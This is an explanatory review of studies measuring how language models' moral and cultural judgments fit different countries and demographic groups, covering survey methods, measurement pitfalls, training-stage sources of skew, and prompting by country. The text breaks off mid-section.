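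As Dolan describes the study, the human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries who had rated statements about the six moral foundations on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers weighted these ratings to match each country's population by age and sex. They then asked several versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would rate the same statements. They asked each question ten times, collecting 103,680 model answers, and ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro.

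The GPT models tended to overestimate the moral concerns of people in Western countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, and to underestimate those of people in non-Western countries, including Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Among the moral foundations, they overestimated care and authority in Western countries and underestimated equality and purity in most countries, especially the less Western ones.

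The researchers measured the error for each country as a Euclidean distance. They squared the difference between the estimated and actual score on each of the six foundations, added the squares and took the square root. A model that is off by 0.3 on all six foundations has a distance of √(6 × 0.09), or about 0.73, the same as a model that is right about five and off by 0.73 on the other. The separate results for each foundation matter because the distance doesn't show which foundation the model got wrong or in which direction.

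The distances were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?* (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) reports that stereotyping was worst in the Middle East. Atari suggests that models may be more accurate about countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden.

To test whether the models did badly because the prompts were in English, the team surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English isn't the main language, using translations into languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in those languages too. The models still underestimated the moral values of the non-Western populations.

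The researchers also tested whether the result depended on how the questionnaire divides up morality. They repeated the comparison with Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that treats morality as seven ways of cooperating, including helping family, returning favors and being brave. Across 63 countries and 29 languages, the estimates for non-Western populations were again far off.

### Who answered, and how readily they agree

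The study's clearest weakness is that the researchers collected the main human sample online. In a country where few people are online, those who answer are probably richer, better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their neighbors. Weighting by age and sex doesn't correct for that. But if Nigerians who fill in online questionnaires have more Western views than other Nigerians, the models' estimates would be even farther from the views of Nigerians in general than the study found. On the other hand, people who choose to answer a survey about morality may care about morality more than average, which would make the models' estimates look too low.

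People in some countries also agree more readily with whatever statement a survey presents, which would raise their scores on all six foundations even if they were no more concerned about morality. A model that didn't allow for this would underestimate all six scores. The underestimates would still be errors, because the researchers asked how people would answer. But the tendency to agree weakens Zewail's stronger interpretation, quoted in UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Leads New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, that the models portray less WEIRD nations "as less morally concerned than they actually are."

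The models should also be compared with human experts, who make large errors of the same kind. *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists* (Rutar, 2026) describes a study in which most cultural psychologists expected Americans to agree more than Chinese people with the statement "Winning is everything." Chinese people agreed more, averaging 3.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 2.3 for Americans. A researcher without survey data for a country may be choosing between a model's stereotype and an expert's.

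### Correlations by country and topic

Other studies have tested models on particular acts instead of general moral concerns. They usually use the 19 questions in the World Values Survey about what is justifiable and eight questions that Pew asked in 39 countries in 2013. Each data point is one topic in one country, such as divorce in Nigeria.

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, mostly compared the token probabilities a model assigned to a sentence like "In Nigeria, divorce is always justifiable" and to the same sentence ending in "never justifiable". They averaged the difference over five pairs of opposite terms and two ways of phrasing the sentence, then correlated these averages with the survey answers. Because the sentences name a country, the scores are closer to estimates of that country's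 views than to the model's default answers.

Models tuned to follow instructions often did better than older or smaller ones. On the World Values Survey, the correlation was 0.54 for GPT-3.5, 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.44 for Gemma 2 9B. Size alone didn't help. Llama 2 70B scored −0.33, and Llama 3.3 70B, a newer model tuned to follow instructions, scored 0.04. The researchers couldn't get token probabilities for OpenAI's chat models, so they asked those models for a number from −1 to 1. Some of the GPT models' advantage may come from this easier method.

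In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) applied both methods to 20 models released between 2020 and 2025. To get a direct rating, they told the model to recall a country's norms on the topic, reason about whether people there would accept the act, and then give a score. This improved the correlation for every model. The highest correlations were 0.90 for Claude 3 Opus and 0.89 for GPT-4o and Gemini Pro. An earlier study they cite found 0.35 to 0.41 for GPT-3.

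Four models appear in both papers. Their correlations with the World Values Survey were:

| Model | *Exploring Cultural Variations* | *EvalMORAAL*, token probabilities | *EvalMORAAL*, rating after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.04 (token probabilities) | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 (rating) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.47 (rating) | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 (rating) | 0.80 | 0.89 |

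The Llama figures are the most striking. Two overlapping teams, working with the same survey, the same model and much the same sentences, got 0.04 and 0.66. They used slightly different pairs of terms and calculated the scores differently. A correlation of 0.04 would mean that the model knows nothing about the subject, so anyone who read only the earlier paper would have badly underestimated it. (The token-probability figures for OpenAI's models are the least certain in the table, given the earlier team's trouble in getting them.)

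A model's predictions can correlate highly with the survey data while capturing little about how countries differ, because people nearly everywhere condemn stealing more than divorce. If differences between topics account for half of the variance in the data, a model that gave each topic's world average for every country would have a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71. On that assumption, Claude 3 Opus must use some information about how countries differ to reach its correlation, but GPT-3.5 need not.

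*EvalMORAAL* also found a regional gap. Averaged over the models, the correlation was 0.82 in Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere, with the weakest results in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. Part of this gap could arise even if the models were equally accurate everywhere. Suppose people in one country rate four acts at −0.8, −0.4, 0 and 0.4, while people in a stricter country rate them at −0.9, −0.8, −0.7 and −0.6. If a model's ratings in both countries are 0.2 too high for the first and last acts and 0.2 too low for the middle two, the correlation is 0.91 for the more permissive country and 0.49 for the stricter one. The errors are the same size, but they lower the correlation more where people's ratings vary less. The distances in the study of moral foundations don't have this problem, so they are better evidence that models are less accurate about non-Western countries.

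The two papers also treated unanswered questions in ways that could distort the survey averages. *Exploring Cultural Variations* counted a missing answer as 0 on a scale that runs from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10. If 10% of a country's respondents don't answer and the rest average 4, the country's score drops to 3.6, as if those people had condemned the act more strongly than the scale allows. *EvalMORAAL* counted a missing answer as the midpoint, which makes a country look more neutral than it is. Both methods distort the averages most where many people decline to answer, which may well be where a topic is taboo.

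### Models that make countries look alike

A model can be wrong about a country without favoring the West if it gives similar answers for every country. *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that small versions of GPT-2, OPT, BLOOM and Qwen did this. Countries differ widely on sex before marriage, where the variance of their average survey scores was 0.219, but the variance of the models' scores was at most 0.014. Across all 19 topics, the variance averaged 0.075 in the survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models.

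These figures depend partly on how the researchers turned token probabilities into scores, since these have no natural unit of moral approval. But the models' scores also didn't vary most on the topics where countries disagreed most, and Qwen and BLOOM ranked homosexuality among the topics of greatest agreement. When the researchers asked the models whether two countries' views were similar, about 50% of the answers were correct, no better than guessing.

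None of these models had more than 774 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and GPT-2 dates from 2019, so their failure is weak evidence about current chatbots. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports the same tendency in a set of models that includes the larger Qwen 7B, though for broad cultural values rather than moral judgments. The models described all countries very similarly, placing them near the middle of almost every one of the six scales.

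This tendency could explain some of the model errors reported in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*. Suppose the average purity score is 3.0 in the United States and 4.2 in Nigeria, and a model estimates 3.6 for both. It overestimates Americans by 0.6 and underestimates Nigerians by 0.6. If people in Western countries generally give lower ratings, a model that barely distinguishes countries would overestimate moral concern in the West and underestimate it elsewhere, which is the pattern the paper found.

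Understating the differences between countries wouldn't by itself explain why the errors are largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. If a model estimated 3.3 for both Americans and Nigerians, and was off by 0.3 for Americans and 0.9 for Nigerians, its estimate would be closer to the American answer. The evidence best fits the explanation that models understate the differences between countries and that their estimates lean toward Western answers. A researcher could separate the two problems by spreading all the estimates apart by the same factor and checking whether those for non-Western countries were still less accurate.

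### Whether the tests measure anything stable

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the results of survey tests of cultural alignment may reflect the format of the test. They asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA, a collection drawn from the World Values Survey and Pew's global polls. They varied only the order of the answer options (high to low or low to high) and whether the model had to reply with a number or the option's text.

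The standard deviation between the 15 countries in their data was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the changes in format often moved a model's answers by more than that. A researcher looking for the country whose answers were closest to a model's could therefore get a different country by reversing the order of the options. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers in moral tasks also changed when "Case 1" and "Case 2" were merely relabeled "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about models' moral judgments cannot be accepted.

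Khan and colleagues also found that a model's closeness to a culture on some values poorly predicted its closeness on others. This weakens *Which Humans?* as evidence about moral judgment, because few of its questions were moral.

Khan and colleagues also retested a study of moral choices. Another team had made models choose between outcomes such as saving ten lives in the United States and saving ten in Nigeria, and had drawn conclusions about how models value lives. With indifference added as an option, the main findings didn't replicate. When a model has to choose, a slight preference for whichever option comes first can look like a moral ranking of nations.

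Instability makes any claim that a certain model is closest to a certain country very doubtful. It matters less for the −0.70 correlation, because random changes in GPT's answers would lower its similarity to every nation but wouldn't make it less similar to Ethiopia than to Canada. The format could produce that correlation only by pushing answers consistently in one direction, which is possible. If GPT tends to choose the option at one end of a scale, it will resemble countries where people do the same, and asking each question 1,000 times won't remove that tendency.

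The case for a Western skew is stronger because it doesn't depend on a single format. Researchers have found the skew in default answers to a values survey, in estimates for two different moral questionnaires, in prompts in several languages, and in ratings of particular acts. But these results are less independent than they seem, because Atari worked on both *Which Humans?* and the study of moral foundations, and the three papers on countries and topics all come from one department in Utrecht. Tests without fixed answer options would be useful because they prevent a model from favoring the first option. *Lessons Without Borders?* (Wu and Piper, 2026) takes this approach by having models write the morals of stories in several languages.

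### Newer models and models from other countries

The newest models in these comparisons, such as Llama 3.3, o1-preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash, date from 2024 or early 2025. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable, so it's reasonable to expect better estimates from them. The best correlations with the World Values Survey more than doubled between GPT-3 and Claude 3 Opus, although some of that increase came from better prompts.

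Better estimates overall don't guarantee a smaller gap between regions. *EvalMORAAL* divided its 20 models into three tiers by accuracy, and in every tier the estimates were best for Western Europe and North America. Atari and colleagues predicted in 2023 that larger models wouldn't necessarily be less WEIRD, because a model can learn from more text without learning from more kinds of people. *Multilingual Large Language Models and cultural diversity* (Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli, 2026) addresses the same question by comparing civic and moral judgments across languages.

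Not all models have the same skew. *Which Humans?* tested only GPT, and the main results on moral foundations also come from GPT models. *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and then judge how favorable each description was. Models from Arabic countries, China, Russia and the West differed in whom they portrayed favorably, and so did models from different American companies. Opinions of political figures aren't moral judgments of acts, but these differences are a reason not to treat language models as a single Western respondent.

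Some evidence suggests that models' answers don't match Western liberal values. *AI Psychometrics* compared several older models' answers to the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire with those of politically moderate Americans. The models put more emphasis on authority, loyalty and purity than the Americans did. These were the models' default answers, not predictions of other people's, so they don't contradict the finding that GPT underestimates how much people in other countries care about purity.

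If the skew comes from where a model is built, a Chinese model should make different errors. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* partly tests this on a related task, estimating opinion about climate policy in 125 countries. The results from DeepSeek, a Chinese model, were comparable but not identical to those of four other models. But the researchers wrote all their prompts in English, and one Chinese model isn't enough to show whether training in another country makes a difference.

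## Which groups within one country are predicted best, and where in training the skew arises

Americans disagree about guns, abortion and religion, so a model whose answers fit Americans better than Pakistanis still can't fit all Americans. Santurkar and colleagues did the founding study of these differences using OpinionQA, a dataset they built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 Pew polls. It contains the answers of 60 overlapping groups of Americans, such as Republicans, widowed people and people earning under $30,000. They asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs the same questions without naming any group, so the results describe the models' default answers. Each group's score is 1 minus the normalized Wasserstein distance between the model's answer distribution and the group's, averaged over the questions.

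Here are some of the scores for four OpenAI models. The first, davinci, is a base model, and OpenAI tuned the other three to follow instructions.

| Group | davinci | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.697 | 0.734 | 0.661 |
| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.708 | 0.761 | 0.711 |
| Did not finish high school | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.750 | 0.684 |
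| Postgraduate | 0.775 | 0.712 | 0.766 | 0.716 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.710 | 0.764 | 0.708 |
| Aged 18–29 | 0.795 | 0.714 | 0.764 | 0.700 |
| Aged 65 or over | 0.770 | 0.707 | 0.752 | 0.698 |

The base model fit very conservative and very liberal people about equally well. The most heavily tuned model, text-davinci-003, fit very liberal people better than very conservative people by 0.050. Its score was lower than the base model's for both groups, by 0.111 for very conservative people and 0.057 for very liberal people. Tuning moved the model's answers away from everyone's and, among the ideological groups, furthest from those of very conservative people, so it's misleading to say only that tuning made the model more liberal. The fit worsened for everyone partly because text-davinci-003 usually gave one option more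 than 99% of the probability.

The same reversal appears for education, income and religion. The base model fit people who hadn't finished high school better than postgraduates, and Protestants better than atheists. Text-davinci-003 reversed both orders.

Santurkar and colleagues name people over 65, widowed people and Mormons as groups that all nine models represented poorly. This fits the base models, but text-davinci-003 scored almost the same with people over 65 (0.698) as with people under 30 (0.700). Its lowest score with any of the 60 groups was 0.661, for very conservative people. It also leaned different ways on different topics, and its answers on religion were closest to those of conservatives.

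Only some of the opinions in these polls are moral. The polls cover whether growing human organs in genetically engineered animals would take technology too far, which is a moral question for many people. They also cover how often people worry about debt and whether organic vegetables are healthier.

### Whether the group differences are real

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, argue that scores like these depend mostly on how evenly each group's answers are split. They gave 43 models, including GPT-4, 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey on matters such as sex and health insurance. The models tended to choose whichever answer was labeled "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the options, base models gave every answer nearly equal probability, even on questions where almost all people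 answer the same way.

A model that gives every answer equal odds will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. If one group splits 50–50 on a yes-or-no question and another splits 80–20, a coin flip scores 1.0 with the first group and 0.7 with the second, even though it contains no information about either.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then examined the Pew polls behind OpinionQA. Within their categories, low-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics had the most evenly split answers, and base models had matched these groups best. People over 65 and widowed people had the least evenly split answers. This convincingly explains the base models' results and makes the poor scores of older and widowed people much less interesting.

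The case against the tuned models' results is less clear. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the order of the options could also explain the shift toward liberal, educated and wealthy people. But Santurkar and colleagues had repeated their analysis with the options in other orders and report that their results held.

Later studies in other formats also find that models lean left. *PoliticsBench* (2026) scored the values eight models expressed in role-play scenarios, from −100 (most conservative) to 100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, averaged −7.8, but its scores varied too much to distinguish that average from zero.

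The skew extends beyond default answers. In *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained models on the known opinions of particular Swiss candidates, German parties and American voters to predict their other opinions. The predictions were consistently worse for people and parties in the center and on the right. *The Generation Gap* (Liu, Maturi and colleagues, 2024) compared models with the World Values Survey and found that the models' values were generally closer to those of younger people, especially in the United States, though this varied with the kind of value.

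### Moral judgments of particular acts

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, gave 21 models from six companies 116 short descriptions of someone misbehaving and had them rate how wrong each act was from 0 to 4. The models included GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the acts violate one moral foundation. In a care scenario, a teenager chuckles at an amputee on the subway. In a loyalty scenario, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. Kirgis compared the models' ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans from a study published in 2015.

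On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as worse than the Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity (another name for purity) as milder. The difference was largest for loyalty, where OpenAI's models were especially lenient. American liberals also give care and fairness more weight relative to the other foundations, so the models' ratings resemble a liberal pattern. Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which companies train their models to value.

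Models tend to exaggerate the differences between acts, as the comparisons with psychologists' scenarios showed, and this may explain part of the pattern without any political lean. If people consider disloyalty milder than cruelty, a model that exaggerates the difference will rate cruelty too harshly and disloyalty too leniently. Kirgis's averages for each foundation can't distinguish this effect from a liberal lean, but comparing only loyalty and care violations that people rated equally wrong would do so.

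Other studies of the foundations have found different patterns. *AI Psychometrics* found that older models emphasized authority, loyalty and purity more than moderate Americans did, but it used the more abstract Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Kirgis cites earlier work in which models' answers to the questionnaire were inconsistent with their answers to the scenarios. When Zewail and colleagues asked GPT models how much Americans care about authority, the models also overestimated it. A model can apparently judge disobedience leniently and still overestimate how much it bothers Americans.

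### Why better models can be further away

Kirgis found that, for almost every company, the more capable models were further from the human ratings. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer, as were the other companies' smaller and older models. The human ratings are at least ten years old, so some of the distance could come from changes in what Americans think.

This seems to contradict the evidence that newer models correlate better with survey answers across countries, with correlations of up to 0.90. It also contrasts with the finding that larger models match human moral and political values more closely, which *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes to *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024).

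Kirgis's findings are compatible with the country studies, partly because they asked models different questions. The country studies asked models to estimate what people in a named country would accept, while Kirgis asked for the model's default answer. A model can learn more about what people think while its own verdicts move away from theirs.

The two measures also differ, since a correlation can rise while the distance between the ratings grows. Suppose people and two models rate four acts from 0 to 4:

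| | Cruelty | Cheating | Disloyalty | Disobedience | Correlation with people | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | – | – |
| Weaker model | 2.6 | 3.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 0.72 | 0.4 |
| Stronger model | 3.7 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.5 |

The weaker model rates cheating as worse than cruelty, and disobedience as worse than disloyalty. The stronger one ranks all four acts in the same order as people do, and its correlation with them is perfect, but its ratings are further from theirs than the weaker model's are. It rates cruelty and cheating more harshly than people do, and disloyalty and disobedience more leniently, as Kirgis's models did. He also reports that the models' rankings of the scenarios by foundation roughly matched people's, which fits this explanation.

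### The people who label moral datasets

One possible source of the skew is the people whose judgments go into moral datasets. Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) tested this in *NLPositionality* with 300 items from Social Chemistry, the dataset that supplied most of Delphi's training examples. They recruited 612 volunteers through a website where people take part in studies to learn about themselves, and asked them to rate how acceptable the acts were. They then correlated each group's average ratings with the dataset's labels, Delphi's answers and GPT-4's answers.

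| Group | Judgments collected | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| College-educated | 4,489 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Did not reach high school | 406 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| White | 3,102 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Black | 465 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Aged 20–30 | 4,066 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Aged 30–40 | 870 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Aged 70–80 | 68 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

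Santy and colleagues conclude that the dataset and both models fit young, white, college-educated people best. They note that Social Chemistry's own annotators were mostly white, college-educated American women in their thirties, and that a dataset's labels tend to match the views of the kinds of people who labeled it.

But the groups with high correlations also supplied the most judgments. White volunteers gave about ten judgments per item and Black volunteers fewer than two, so the Black average is much noisier, which lowers its correlation. Agreement within each group was slightly above 0.5, which suggests that about half of the variance in single judgments is noise. In that case, a true correlation of 0.77 with both groups would appear as roughly 0.74 for white volunteers and 0.6 for Black volunteers. The observed correlations for Social Chemistry were 0.73 and 0.61, so the racial gap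 could come almost entirely from the difference in sample size.

The results for age suggest the same conclusion. The dataset fit people in their twenties better than people in their thirties, though it should fit those in their thirties best if annotators passed on the views of their generation. People in their twenties had also given almost five times as many judgments. To test for a real difference, researchers would need to draw the same number of judgments from each group and recalculate the correlations.

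Even if the differences are real, these annotators can only have shaped models trained on their labels, such as Delphi. For other models, they mainly affect evaluation, because a model that scores well on Social Chemistry has matched the judgments of the people who labeled it.

### The people who write the training text

A skew in who writes online text could affect every language model. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used other language models to label each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only a few percent of the documents were political. For every right-leaning document, there were 1.7 to 2.6 left-leaning ones in the text used to train the base models, and 4.5 to 6.3 in the data used to tune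 OLMo 3.

The researchers then compared the stances in the data with the models' own stances on eight policy issues, such as migration and social welfare. The correlation averaged 0.88. It was already 0.91 or higher for OLMo 3's base model, so the lean existed before any tuning.

However, each of these correlations comes from only eight issues, and Ceron and colleagues caution that they don't prove the training data caused the models' stances. The stances in the different collections of training text also correlated with one another at 0.96 on average, so a model that leaned left for any reason would have matched all of them. Changing the political balance of the text and retraining the model would be a much better test of causation.

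The left lean of base models here is compatible with OpinionQA's finding that they were closest to moderates and people with low incomes. A base model can slightly favor the left-leaning answer on most questions and still assign the answers such similar probabilities that it best fits the most divided groups.

### The people who write and rate example answers

A company usually tunes a base model in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies. In preference optimization, which includes most human-feedback tuning, it learns from comparisons in which one reply is rated better than another. People often blame the skew on the raters who make these comparisons.

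The main evidence that the skew comes from the raters is that the groups OpenAI's tuned models fit best resemble the crowdworkers OpenAI described for its InstructGPT models. Those crowdworkers were mostly young and college-educated, and almost none were over 65. Santurkar and colleagues, who point out the resemblance, add that the people who worked on OpenAI's commercial models may have been different.

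In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models, regularly asking them 550 questions about 11 contested topics during training and recording whether each reply was supportive, opposed or neutral. Most of the change happened early in supervised fine-tuning, and its direction depended on the training examples. On immigration, one Llama model's share of neutral replies rose by 38 percentage points after training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions and replies, its share of supportive replies rose by 15 points instead.

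Preference optimization then had little effect on the models' values, because the better and worse replies in standard datasets usually expressed similar values. When the researchers built a dataset in which the better and worse replies expressed different values, preference optimization did change the models' values.

OpenAI's models fit this account fairly well. The gap between very liberal and very conservative people was −0.004 for davinci, 0.011 for text-davinci-001, 0.027 for text-davinci-002 and 0.050 for text-davinci-003. OpenAI produced the 001 and 002 models by supervised fine-tuning on replies people had written, so some of the tilt appeared before the last step. (The series isn't a clean experiment, because text-davinci-002 started from a different base model.) If this is right, the people who write the examples deserve at least as much attention as the raters.

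Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, varied the amount of human-feedback training that an Anthropic model received. They were surprised to find that this had no strong effect on whose opinions the model matched. One would expect this if the replies that raters compared differed little in values. The result doesn't contradict OpinionQA's, because Durmus and colleagues compared the model with whole countries, and a move from conservative toward liberal Americans might barely change which country a model resembles.

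Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, studied the raters' influence more directly by testing reward models, which learn from raters' comparisons to score replies. Those scores then guide the chatbot's training. Seven open reward models best fit people from the American South with little formal education, nearly the opposite of the supposed bias toward educated liberals. But this result may have the same flaw as those for base models. Reward models that score the options similarly will also fit the most evenly divided groups, which include low-income people, whom Elle's models fit well. Comparing the reward models with a baseline that gives every option equal odds would show how much of the result remains after accounting for this.

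Ratings may still contribute to the skew. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 toward one side of cultural disagreements, such as individualism over collectivism. With supervised fine-tuning, the models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions, including questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training. Training on comparisons also made the models choose that side more and more often. A consistent tilt in the examples or ratings on some topics could therefore spread to moral questions that no rater saw. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in commercial models, whose training combines many aims.

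### The rules that developers set

Developers also choose principles for their models to follow. Durmus and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained partly on written principles, some of which drew on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States. By default, its answers were still most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Those few principles didn't remove the skew, and we can't tell whether they reduced it without testing a version of the model trained on different principles.

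Differences between companies are better evidence that developers' choices matter. Kirgis found that models from the same company tended to cluster together, and Grok's political scores in *PoliticsBench* differed from those of the other seven models. But companies differ in training text, examples, raters and rules all at once, and Kirgis acknowledges that he can't tell which stage produced the differences he found.

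Researchers could narrow down where the skew in moral judgments arises by giving Kirgis's 116 scenarios to OLMo 3 at each stage of its training. Versions from before and after each stage are public, along with the training data. If the base model already treated disloyalty too leniently, the raters couldn't be the original cause.

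## Whether naming a country, a group or a language removes the skew

One explanation for why models' answers fit some populations better than others is that the skew is only a default. A model can predict what Russians or Jordanians think, but its answers resemble an educated Westerner's unless the prompt asks about Russians or Jordanians. In that case, a better prompt would fix the problem. The other explanation is that the model has too little information about these populations, and naming them in a prompt can't supply it.

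The country studies are evidence against the strongest form of the first explanation. Zewail and colleagues named the country in their questions, and in nine countries also used the local language, but the models' estimates were still worse outside the West. However, researchers have to ask the same questions with and without the country's name to find out how much naming it helps.

A prompt can also improve a model's predictions without removing the skew. If naming the group raises the fit from 0.80 to 0.85 for liberals and from 0.70 to 0.75 for conservatives, the gap between the two groups is still 0.10.

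### One question about Russians

Durmus and colleagues compared three ways of asking the 2,556 multiple-choice questions in GlobalOpinionQA, most of which come from Pew's polls. They first gave an Anthropic model the questions as written. They then asked it how someone from each of six countries would answer. Finally, they asked the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish without naming a country. The model translated the questions, and native speakers on the team checked the translations.

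They compared the model's token probabilities with the share of people in each country who gave each answer. Their similarity score was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance. This distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they overlap less. Unlike Wasserstein distance, it ignores the order of the options.

Naming a country worked well on average. When the prompt named China or Russia, the model's answers became most similar to those of people there. Translating the prompt didn't have this effect. When prompted in Russian, the model still gave answers closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russians.

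A good average can hide large errors on individual questions. One Pew question asks whether sex between unmarried adults is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable, not a moral issue, or dependent on the situation. About 31% of Americans and 31% of Russians call it unacceptable. By default, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 0.8% and "depends on the situation" 67.3%. When the researchers asked how a Russian would answer, the model gave "morally unacceptable" 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%, although 42.1% of Russians chose the latter.

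For the answer "unacceptable", naming Russia increased the error from about 30 percentage points to about 43. An accurate model would have predicted the same share for Americans and Russians. Naming Russia instead replaced an answer that was too permissive for either country with a stereotype of Russians. The model's written reply cited traditional family values and Orthodox Christian morality.

The model put 73.9% on "unacceptable", but the most common Russian answer was "acceptable", so it was wrong about which way people leaned as well as how divided they were. Tuned models tend to put most of their probability on one answer. That overconfidence could explain the high figure, but not why the model favored the wrong answer. Durmus and colleagues suggest that it had seen too little text about particular countries and had learned only superficial associations.

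Naming the country did help on another question, about whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protests or the government should be able to stop them. When asked about people in Turkey, the model predicted that they would favor letting the government intervene, as 57% of them did. When asked the same question in Turkish with no country named, it chose free speech. Durmus and colleagues picked these questions as illustrations, so the results don't show how often naming a country produces a stereotype rather than a better prediction.

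### Where naming the country helps

The broadest evidence that naming a country helps comes from Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They tested five OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o, on ten survey questions that political scientists use to place countries on a two-dimensional map of values. One dimension runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. They told each model to answer first as an average human being, and then as one born and living in each of 107 countries and territories. They measured how far the model's position on the map was from that of each country's people.

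Naming the country reduced the average distance for every model. It fell from 2.42 to 1.57 for GPT-4o and from 2.69 to 1.65 for GPT-4, but only from 2.39 to 2.11 for GPT-3. With GPT-4o, the fit improved for 71% of the countries, which leaves about 31 where it did not. The results for individual countries varied enormously:

| | GPT-4o's distance, no country named | Distance with the country named |
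|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

Neither explanation accounts for the whole table. GPT-4o's answers would be unlikely to come so close to Jordanians' if it had learned nothing about them. But if it had learned what Finns value and only needed a prompt to apply it, naming Finland should have changed almost nothing, because its answers were already very close to Finns'. Instead, naming Finland moved its answers far from theirs.

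When a prompt names a country, the model may shift its predictions in roughly the right direction but by the wrong amount. Jordan was the country farthest from GPT-4o's default, so even a crude shift toward traditional values would have improved the predictions for it. Where the default already fits, a shift in any direction makes the fit worse. Naming countries can therefore narrow the gap between regions partly by making predictions about some rich European countries worse.

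The test covers only ten questions about broad values, so it is weak evidence of how well models predict verdicts on particular acts. Later studies of cultural values also found both gains and failures. In *The American Ghost in the Machine* (2025), naming the country reduced the total distance across six countries for seven of eight models. The fit improved by 19% for Japan and 17% for China, but the United States still had the best fit. Newer models weren't always easier to steer. GPT-4 had the lowest total distance with the country named, while GPT-5 came close only to the United States. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) used software to search for better prompts for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model. This improved the average fit further but still failed for some countries.

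### Asking for an estimate or an imitation

How the prompt mentions the country matters too. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) gave 101 questions from the World Values Survey to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They covered 13 countries and seven languages, and for each country they asked in a language that people there had used to answer the survey. One version of the prompt named no country. The others stated that the user was from the country, told the model to answer as if it were from there, or asked how someone from there would answer.

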